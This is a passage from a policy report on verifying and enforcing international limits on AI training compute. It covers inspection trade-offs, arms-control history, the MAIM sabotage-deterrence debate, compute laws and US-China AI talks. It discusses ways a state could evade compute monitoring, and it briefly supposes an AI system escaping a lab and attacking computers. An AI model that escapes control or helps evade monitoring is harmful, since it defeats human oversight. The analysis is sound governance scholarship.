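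An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second, enough to send hundreds of thousands of words in several seconds. An update to a model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, would take 23 days to send. The 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cheater who compressed the updates a hundredfold could send one in under six hours, so inspectors would have to allow for future compression methods when they set the limit.

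This approach requires inspectors to enter the building and check the cables, but not to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They also describe a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. In late 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most of the other mechanisms they reviewed to need years of research.

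Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in July 2025. They doubted taps and sensors as well as security features in chips, so they thought only the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance at short notice. They outlined a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but nobody had built most of these solutions or tested them against attack.

If Vesta needed an inspection system in 2026, it would therefore have to rely mainly on people: inspectors to count chips and check cables, staff willing to talk, and its own spies. Some of the technology is in use for easier tasks. Chipmakers sell versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test models confidentially. Those participants wanted the test to work, unlike a state hiding a forbidden run, which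 would try to defeat it.

### Enough access, but not too much

Rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and they should often prefer limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a "transparency-security trade-off". Inspectors must see enough to expose cheating, but if they see too much, their government may choose to exploit what it has learned rather than keep the agreement.

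In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state, here called Norland, can try to arm in secret. The other can respond with war, sanctions or its own build-up, all of which the model treats as costly conflict. The table lists the model's quantities, with invented values and simpler letters than Coe and Vaynman use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to the present one | 0.9 |
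| λ | Chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that Vesta detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | varies |
| A | What Norland gets from conflict once it has armed | 7 |
| P | What Norland gets if Vesta catches and punishes it | 4 |
| N | What Norland gets if there is no deal | 4 |
| S | What the two states together gain from a deal, compared with the punishment | 0.53 |
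| E | What Vesta gets from conflict while Norland is open to inspectors | varies |

The states are dividing something worth 1 in each period, or 1 / (1 − δ) over all time, which is 10 here. The first condition for a deal with inspections is that Norland must not want to cheat:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (A − P) − k

The right side is Norland's expected gain from trying to arm, minus the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most that Vesta can offer for good behavior, multiplied by the chance that Norland loses it. Norland loses it if Vesta detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds, since Norland would then reveal its new strength to demand concessions. With the example values, the minimum τ is just under 0.3.

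The second condition concerns what inspection gives away:

1 + δ × E + δ × [λ × A + (1 − λ) × N] − k ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

Vesta could turn on Norland while the inspectors' information was fresh, an option worth E to Vesta. Norland could throw the inspectors out and start arming openly. A deal has to offer each state at least as much as its alternative. If inspections reveal too much, E becomes too high for any deal to satisfy both states. In the example, this happens when E exceeds about 5.8.

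| Monitoring | τ | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.10 | 4.0 | No deal, because Norland would cheat |
| Power meters and a sampled log | 0.50 | 4.5 | A deal is possible |
| Inspectors free to go anywhere | 0.95 | 6.5 | No deal, because Vesta would exploit what it learned |

Vesta's monitoring here can miss half of all attempts in any one period and still deter Norland, because Norland would have to keep trying for many periods. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. That result assumes that Vesta will respond to what it detects, the same assumption that made inspection games look so favorable.

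In the mathematical appendix, Norland keeps inspectors out when there is no deal, even though everyone already knows it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain that it does so to protect its position in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. A rule that counts refusal against a state will sometimes punish one that is hiding only its weaknesses, but without such a rule, cheats would refuse inspection.

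### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programs had continued. Iraq's earlier concealment had made that belief reasonable. Inspectors had learned of much of its biological weapons program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel.

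Saddam also had good reason to fear inspections. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its people in inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and he slept in the palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime.

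Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is hard to establish, because Washington had other complaints about Saddam and might not have believed the results of even a very thorough inspection. Iraq is better evidence for the narrower point that an innocent state may behave exactly like a guilty one.

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain refused to accept inspectors. Its Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared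 that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. An AI developer might likewise refuse inspectors to keep rivals or investors from finding out that its cluster worked badly.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit missile sites "anytime, anywhere." It later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. This is the closest precedent for the devices that Baker and colleagues hope to build. However, those devices would have to detect a forbidden training run on permitted chips with changeable software,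 rather than a large object with fixed dimensions.

Coe and Vaynman note that these three rivalries account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in important cases, but the figure does not measure what share of that spending easier inspection would have prevented.

### Where AI clusters fit

States accept inspectors at nuclear plants but not at satellite factories. To explain such differences, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapons technologies on two scales: distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means that inspectors need to see more, and high integration means that they will learn more about other things while they look.

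| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits were relatively easy to verify | Warships and combat aircraft: states watched from outside or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and recent space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone." The main agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept IAEA inspectors.

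Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An AI cluster seems to belong there if the limit is on training runs, because permitted and forbidden jobs run on the same chips, and the cluster may also do work for scientists, banks, intelligence agencies and the army. But a huge data center belongs in the same category as warships if the limit is on the size of a site, because observers can identify it fairly easily, and states might police that limit from outside.

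A technology can also become more or less distinguishable over time. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two countries reached a limit in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had also changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell them apart, partly because the missiles were now in underground silos. Both explanations may be right, and an AI agreement could draw on either. States could improve their sensors, or they could make permitted clusters look different from forbidden ones by limiting the links between chips. Moving military work into separate buildings would also leave inspectors with less to discover.

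Vaynman and Volpe say that technology does not determine whether states agree. They also classified each technology by their own judgment, and only five of their cases fall in the dead zone. AI's placement is therefore a good reason to expect difficulty, but it does not prove that an agreement is impossible.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a workable inspection system leaves some doubt, and the parties have to decide how much to tolerate. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the defense magazine *War on the Rocks*, Daley (2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States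 asked for seven.

Seismologists could not have said whether three or seven inspections was the right number. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 6 percent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 14 percent chance with seven. If better instruments reduced the list to ten tremors, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. Better instruments would have helped more than four extra inspections.

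By the calculation used earlier in this report, even a 14 percent chance of detection deters only if the penalty is more than six times the gain and a response is certain. Whether that was good enough was a political judgment about how much harm one secret test would do and how badly each government wanted the ban. Besides the gap between three and seven inspections, disagreements about inspection procedures and treaty language were also obstacles. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

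Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a ban used a real technical problem. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and what other traces the cheater left. Opponents assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be. Both sides made technical claims, but neither could use science to settle how much risk to accept.

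A limit on training compute would invite the same argument. Vesta might insist on a 95 percent chance of catching any run above 10^26 FLOP within three days, while Norland offered a 70 percent chance within two weeks. Opponents would cite each new paper on distributed training or data compression to argue that the agreement could not be verified. Some of those objections would be sound, and legislators would have trouble telling which.

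### Better analysis and more leakage

Daley argues that better analysis technology could make agreement harder, even though it should let Vesta learn more from less access. Vesta can use the same software that spots a forbidden run in Norland's data to learn about everything else in that data. Repeated reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how reliable Norland's computing would be in a crisis. Norland also has to consider what software five years from now could find in data it hands over today.

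Daley expects this to become a cycle. Norland fears what Vesta might infer, so it gives Vesta less data. This leaves Vesta with more doubt, and its legislators demand more access before they will approve the agreement. Norland then worries more about spying.

One reply is that Vesta already analyzes satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers without Norland's permission, and an agreement does not add to that leakage. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that better technology for this kind of outside monitoring makes agreements more likely, because states can rely on it without letting inspectors in. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the deal is at risk only if the inspections raise E too far. Daley's cycle therefore applies best to data that Norland has to supply, which includes most of what Vesta would need to check a training run.

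For that data, Vaynman stresses what she calls demonstrable control, which means that a device collects only the agreed information and Norland can confirm that it does. Daley wants AI monitoring to meet a similar standard, which he calls filterability. Under that standard, the monitor should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on.

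Privacy-preserving checks are the best hope of limiting what an inspection gives away. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Nuclear researchers have worked on using such proofs to confirm that two warheads are the same without disclosing their design. For AI, a secure computer might check whether Norland's log contains any run above the limit and report only "yes" or "no."

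Limiting the computer to one yes-or-no answer a day would do a great deal to prevent theft. Those answers come to 365 bits a year, while a model with a trillion internal numbers at two bytes each takes up 16 trillion bits. Norland could be confident that nobody was stealing its model through the answers, provided the computer had no hidden channel. That is a large assumption, given the hardware problems that Baker and colleagues describe.

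The answers could still reveal something, because the fact that Norland has to prove may itself be sensitive. Daley gives the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. However well a secure computer protected the code, the other side would learn from each declaration that a big new model was coming, and roughly when. Cryptography can't hide this, because the agreement exists to provide that information.

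Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but in August 2026 he still considered it conjecture that a whole inspection system could be made filterable against a hostile state. He suggests that governments, laboratories and chipmakers start testing candidate systems together before any treaty talks. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for monitoring nuclear tests, and their methods later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system.

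Joint tests would also have to measure speed, because stopping a forbidden run requires checks during training and a quick procedure for settling doubts.

Even a fast and perfectly private system would not persuade every state to join. An agreement to warn of large training runs appeals to governments that expect the lead in AI to keep changing hands, since each would rather avoid surprises. Daley accepts that a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rivals.

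## Deciding what follows detection

Suppose an inspector or an informant has convinced Vesta that Norland broke its promise. Vesta now has to respond, preferably in a way it has already announced.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Who can carry it out | Time to take effect | Cost to whoever does it | Announced in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Governments, researchers, journalists | Days | May reveal how they found out | Seldom as a formal threat |
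| Fines | A regulator or court with power over the owner | Months to years | Legal costs | Yes, in the law |
| Export controls and sanctions | States that supply chips, money or customers | Weeks for new shipments, much longer for chips already delivered | Lost sales, retaliation, quarrels with allies | Sometimes |
| Matching build-up | States with enough chips, power and money | Usually a year or more | Billions of dollars | Seldom |
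| Suspending an agreement | Any party to it | Days to months | Loses the other side's restraint, and its inspectors | Usually, in a withdrawal clause |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber or military forces | Hours, after months of preparation | Retaliation, possibly war | Proposed, but not declared policy |

Most of these responses are too slow to stop a training run, which a large cluster can finish in days or weeks. Fines and sanctions would probably arrive after Norland already had its model. A matching build-up takes even longer and only restores the balance, which Iklé thought was too weak a response to deter a cheater. Suspending an agreement also only restores the balance, and it can be slow too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Vesta could stop a run partway through only by sabotage or with an off switch that Norland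 had agreed to install.

Vesta has more options while Norland is still waiting for its chips. A government can announce its response along with a threshold, as the United States did in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Under that rule, existing data centers that serve Chinese companies above the threshold risk losing future supplies if they do not get a license in time. The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department may restrict imports from them or put companies on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

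The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing Nvidia chips, suggests that announcing a response is easier than carrying it out. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies wanted to blacklist the company, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and officials may have disagreed about the evidence. Still, other companies could reasonably conclude that even strong suspicion among US officials may not lead to a penalty.

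Publicity had more effect. The new rule followed press reports about smuggled chips and about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive alleged to be a Chinese spy. Huang resigned, and Washington tightened the rules for everyone but did not blacklist the suspect.

Export controls also lose force as the target finds substitutes. Bessent said on November 20 that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy with a license, because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If so, a threat to stop selling H200s would put little pressure on China. Rented compute gives Washington more leverage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end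 of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

A supplier can keep that leverage only if no other supplier takes its place. VOA (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The signatories include Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

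### The case for threatening sabotage

The best-known plan for using sabotage as a deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone had it might invent weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so fairly easily. A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the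 project before it is finished, and so should hold back.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, but MAIM is deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and recommend steps to make that position more stable.

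*Superintelligence Strategy* seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade's progress would take a year, and a small lead could become overwhelming.

A rival could respond in increasingly severe ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder:

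1. Espionage against a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open sabotage, such as deleting code or launching cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on those sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

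Starting near the bottom of the escalation ladder gives the builder a chance to back down. If both sides know the ladder in advance, they are also less likely to mistake an attack on one data center for the start of a general war.

The plan works best if data centers stay large, visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also want large clusters to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

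Satellites cannot show whether the chips are running a recursion, so Vesta is supposed to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. That is probably right for the largest sites, but too optimistic for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

### Would a rival know when to act?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which the threat takes effect. The builder must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and to communicate it clearly. The other four are that rivals can act on the threat, that they are willing to, that the threat outweighs the builder's gain, and that the builder responds to costs and benefits.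 MIRI considers the plan's main problem to be the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can watch chips, compute and data centers, but that these may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A rival that counts chips could miss a better algorithm. It could also see chips stockpiled for a national cloud service, take them for a threat, and attack.

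In September, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor information could lead to war, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make mistakes less likely. This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a weaker answer to whether MAIM would deter, because Norland can ignore a threat that depends on something Vesta cannot see.

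The second problem is speed. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that a breakthrough could come before rivals understood what was happening. Fear of missing it might push them to attack early, and waiting would be even harder because each side would know the other was afraid. MIRI adds that a ban on fully automated research draws the line as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If it is faster, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

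The time Vesta has for sabotage is the length of the recursion minus the time it needs to notice the recursion and decide what to do. If the recursion takes six months, and Vesta needs two months to notice and two more to decide, it has two months left. If the recursion takes only three months, it will be over before Vesta has decided. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so projections of its length are a weak basis for a threat that has to work the first time.

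Arnold's third objection is that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. He counts at least a dozen American developers of leading models and calls their security shockingly lax, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to hide or bury. That is true of large training runs, but it does not help much if the decisive advance is an idea. The difference in secrecy could also make deterrence lopsided, because China would know more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones.

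Finally, spying can cause a crisis. A spy who can learn how far a project has advanced may also be able to steal it, and Arnold expects states to respond with more secrecy and false information. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. But their own plan makes the problem harder because the original ladder lists stealing a model as covert sabotage, so Norland could easily mistake an attempt to gather information for an attack.

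MIRI also finds the argument circular. Vesta is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can make that threat only if there is a line it can already monitor without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that deterrence can begin with each state's own spying and develop into agreed verification. This solves the problem only if spying works well enough at the start.

### Would sabotage achieve enough?

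Sabotage might only slow a project down. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. In exercises that simulated an AI race, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept going at a slower pace. Such exercises are weak evidence about real governments, and MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

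Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do more damage by attacking the supply of AI hardware, which they believe a powerful state could block for months or years. Whether the delay is enough depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose Norland is six months ahead of Vesta. If Vesta delays Norland by four months, Norland is still two months ahead, but an eight-month delay puts Vesta in front. If Norland strikes back and delays Vesta equally, Norland keeps its six-month lead.

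In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also object that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it, so a determined government might as well continue and hope the attack fails. Sabotage then has the same weakness as Iklé's restorative measures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. The rival may choose less dangerous methods, or spend so much on protecting its data centers that it slows down. If it refuses to negotiate as the attacks become more severe, others at least learn what it intends. These would be real benefits, but most amount to delay and warning. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect deterrence to work in practice, because few states would accept the whole series of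 escalating responses. In the most severe of these responses, Vesta threatens more than the AI project. MIRI expects such punishment to be more potent, but also much more likely to lead to war.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A government that attacks a data center has to consider how the owner will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Before attacking, it would also need to be very sure that the danger was real. Most governments see AI training as normal business and would see a missile strike on a data center as an outrage.

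Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. The RAND analysts object that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is more so, and that resisting it is self-defense. This argument may persuade a government that already believes the danger is close. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will become that confident in time, especially if the United States and China remain only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

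They also deny that a threat must specify exactly what would trigger it. American generals have been vague about which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try. It also helps critics of MAIM, because the vague threat that may protect the power grid could equally protect a data center, and MAIM depends on rivals being willing to attack data centers.

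Vagueness creates another problem because AI improves in small steps. Norland could automate a little more of its research each month without giving Vesta an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would address this with regular talks and, if those failed, early and limited sabotage to show that a line had been crossed.

That solution conflicts somewhat with Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to another objection. Wildeford and Delaney worry that nobody would know who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But Norland can learn where the line is from sabotage only if it notices the sabotage and connects it with the right part of its program. If a training run fails for no clear reason, the cause could just as well be a software fault.

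Some of the critics would move the limit to something easier to observe. MIRI suggests limiting chip production or the concentration of compute in data centers. Monitors could then rely much more on satellites and supply records, and Vesta would have longer to respond. But states would give up some benefits of advanced AI to avoid a danger they might never reach.

Two of the RAND analysts have since proposed other ways to achieve stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the AI industry more resilient so that the United States can get through the arrival of artificial general intelligence without a desperate race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack, race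 or cheat. But resilience takes time to build and may not reassure a government that fears total defeat.

### What the law can do to a company

Domestic law avoids much of this trouble, partly because a regulator can impose a fine without risking war. Three laws tie duties for AI developers to training compute.

| Law | Compute threshold | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
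| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Power to fine since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
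| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, with the same revenue test | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws forbids a large training run. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Large developers in California must publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The fines for neglecting these duties may deter a company from hiding a model or skipping a safety report, but they give it little reason to train a smaller one.

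The European fine is a much larger threat than California's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine is $600 million. If breaking a rule saved the developer $5 million, a chance of just under 1 percent of being fined would be enough to deter it. A single $1 million fine in California would not deter it even if the fine were certain. However, fines for multiple violations can add up, and lawsuits or bad publicity may cost more. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could hurt more than the fine.

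The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model to check compliance, and California protects employees who report serious dangers. A company could still understate its compute, but it would have to keep its engineers and accountants quiet.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading AI powers have not attached any response to training compute. Their talks in 2026 were about accidents, misuse and military decisions.

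In September Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. The mechanism would cover incidents that threatened national security but not export controls on chips, according to NDTV Profit's *US-China AI Deal To Open Communication 'Hotline'; Trump To Take Final Call*. Later that month President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that they also started a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject exactly where it was.

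The United States and China agreed on the channel but left most of its details open. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported that neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

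A few days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operational. Senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact with one another. Bessent had said on November 10 that the Shenzhen talks would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A fourth meeting between the leaders was due in Miami in December.

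The main AI news from Shenzhen concerned the armed forces. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

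None of these announcements includes a limit on compute or a consequence for exceeding one. A working incident channel could still reduce the risk of war. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But the channel depends on each government reporting its own problems, and a government conducting a secret run would have no reason to call.

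### Drafts that name a limit and a penalty

Private researchers have gone further than the governments. The draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which sets its main training limit at 10^24 FLOP, lists what other states may do if one tries to develop superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would first use measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force.

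The draft grew out of an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, put forward in *TIME* magazine in 2023. He called for an international moratorium on training the most powerful models and wrote that member countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed. His article gave no figure for the limit on training compute, so a government could not have known exactly when it would become a target.

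The draft's limit is set in FLOP, which makes it much clearer than the line in MAIM. It also falls well before superintelligence, which leaves more time for sanctions to work, but a limit this low is much harder to monitor by satellite. The draft still has to rely on the same threat of force that Wildeford and Delaney doubt. Its members might well bomb a data center in a weak state, but a violator with nuclear weapons would have good reason to expect them to stop at sanctions.

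## How rivals react to a build-up they can see

When Vesta sees Norland building halls, it can use sanctions or sabotage to hold Norland back. It might also decide that Norland is too far ahead to catch, or start building halls of its own. Political scientists and economists have studied the last two reactions, mostly in cases involving armies and factories.

### Spending as a signal

A government can announce that it will do whatever it takes to lead in AI even if it would give up after two expensive years. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a state to make such a claim believable. It can sink costs, which means spending money it won't get back whatever happens. Or it can tie its hands, which means making sure it will suffer if it backs down, as a leader does by making a public promise that voters will remember. In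 Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, though this also makes war more likely, because a leader who can't back down may have to fight.

Sinking costs into a cluster is evidence of Norland's determination only if a less determined Norland would refuse to pay for it. Suppose a cluster costs 20, and Vesta will drop out of the race if it takes the cluster as proof of determination. Vesta's exit is worth 30 to a determined Norland and 12 to a half-hearted one. The table shows how each would fare if the cluster also earned money from customers.

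| Earnings from customers | Net cost of cluster | Gain if determined | Gain if half-hearted | What Vesta learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | −8 | Norland is determined |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | −3 | Norland is determined |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 7 | Nothing, since either would build |
| 25 | −5 | 35 | 17 | Nothing, since the cluster pays for itself |

Once earnings pass 8, even a half-hearted Norland would build, so seeing a cluster gives Vesta no reason to drop out. Real AI clusters probably belong near the bottom of the table, at least in their owners' expectations. xAI built the first Colossus site to train its own models, but by May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of it to its competitor Anthropic. An owner that can do this has sunk much less than the construction cost, and building the cluster barely commits it to training its own models.

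Spending with no commercial use would be more revealing. No customer pays extra for a data center deep underground, so if Norland buried one, Vesta could reasonably conclude that Norland expected an attack and meant to carry on regardless.

Branislav Slantchev, another political scientist, argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that military preparations do both things Fearon described. Moving troops to a border costs money whatever happens, and it also improves the odds of winning, which makes a threat to fight more believable. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 and a war would cost 45. A state with a 40 percent chance of winning expects to lose 5 by fighting, so its threat isn't believable. If it spends 10 on preparations that raise the chance to 60 percent, its threat becomes believable, because the 10 is spent whether or not it fights and it now expects to gain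 15 by fighting.

Slantchev's argument describes clusters better than sunk costs alone, because a cluster makes Norland more likely to produce the leading model even if Norland built it only to make money. Vesta therefore has reason to react to the capacity, even if it can learn little from it about Norland's intentions. We can't predict from the argument which way Vesta will react, though, since the same capacity could discourage Vesta or frighten it into building.

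### Building enough to keep others out

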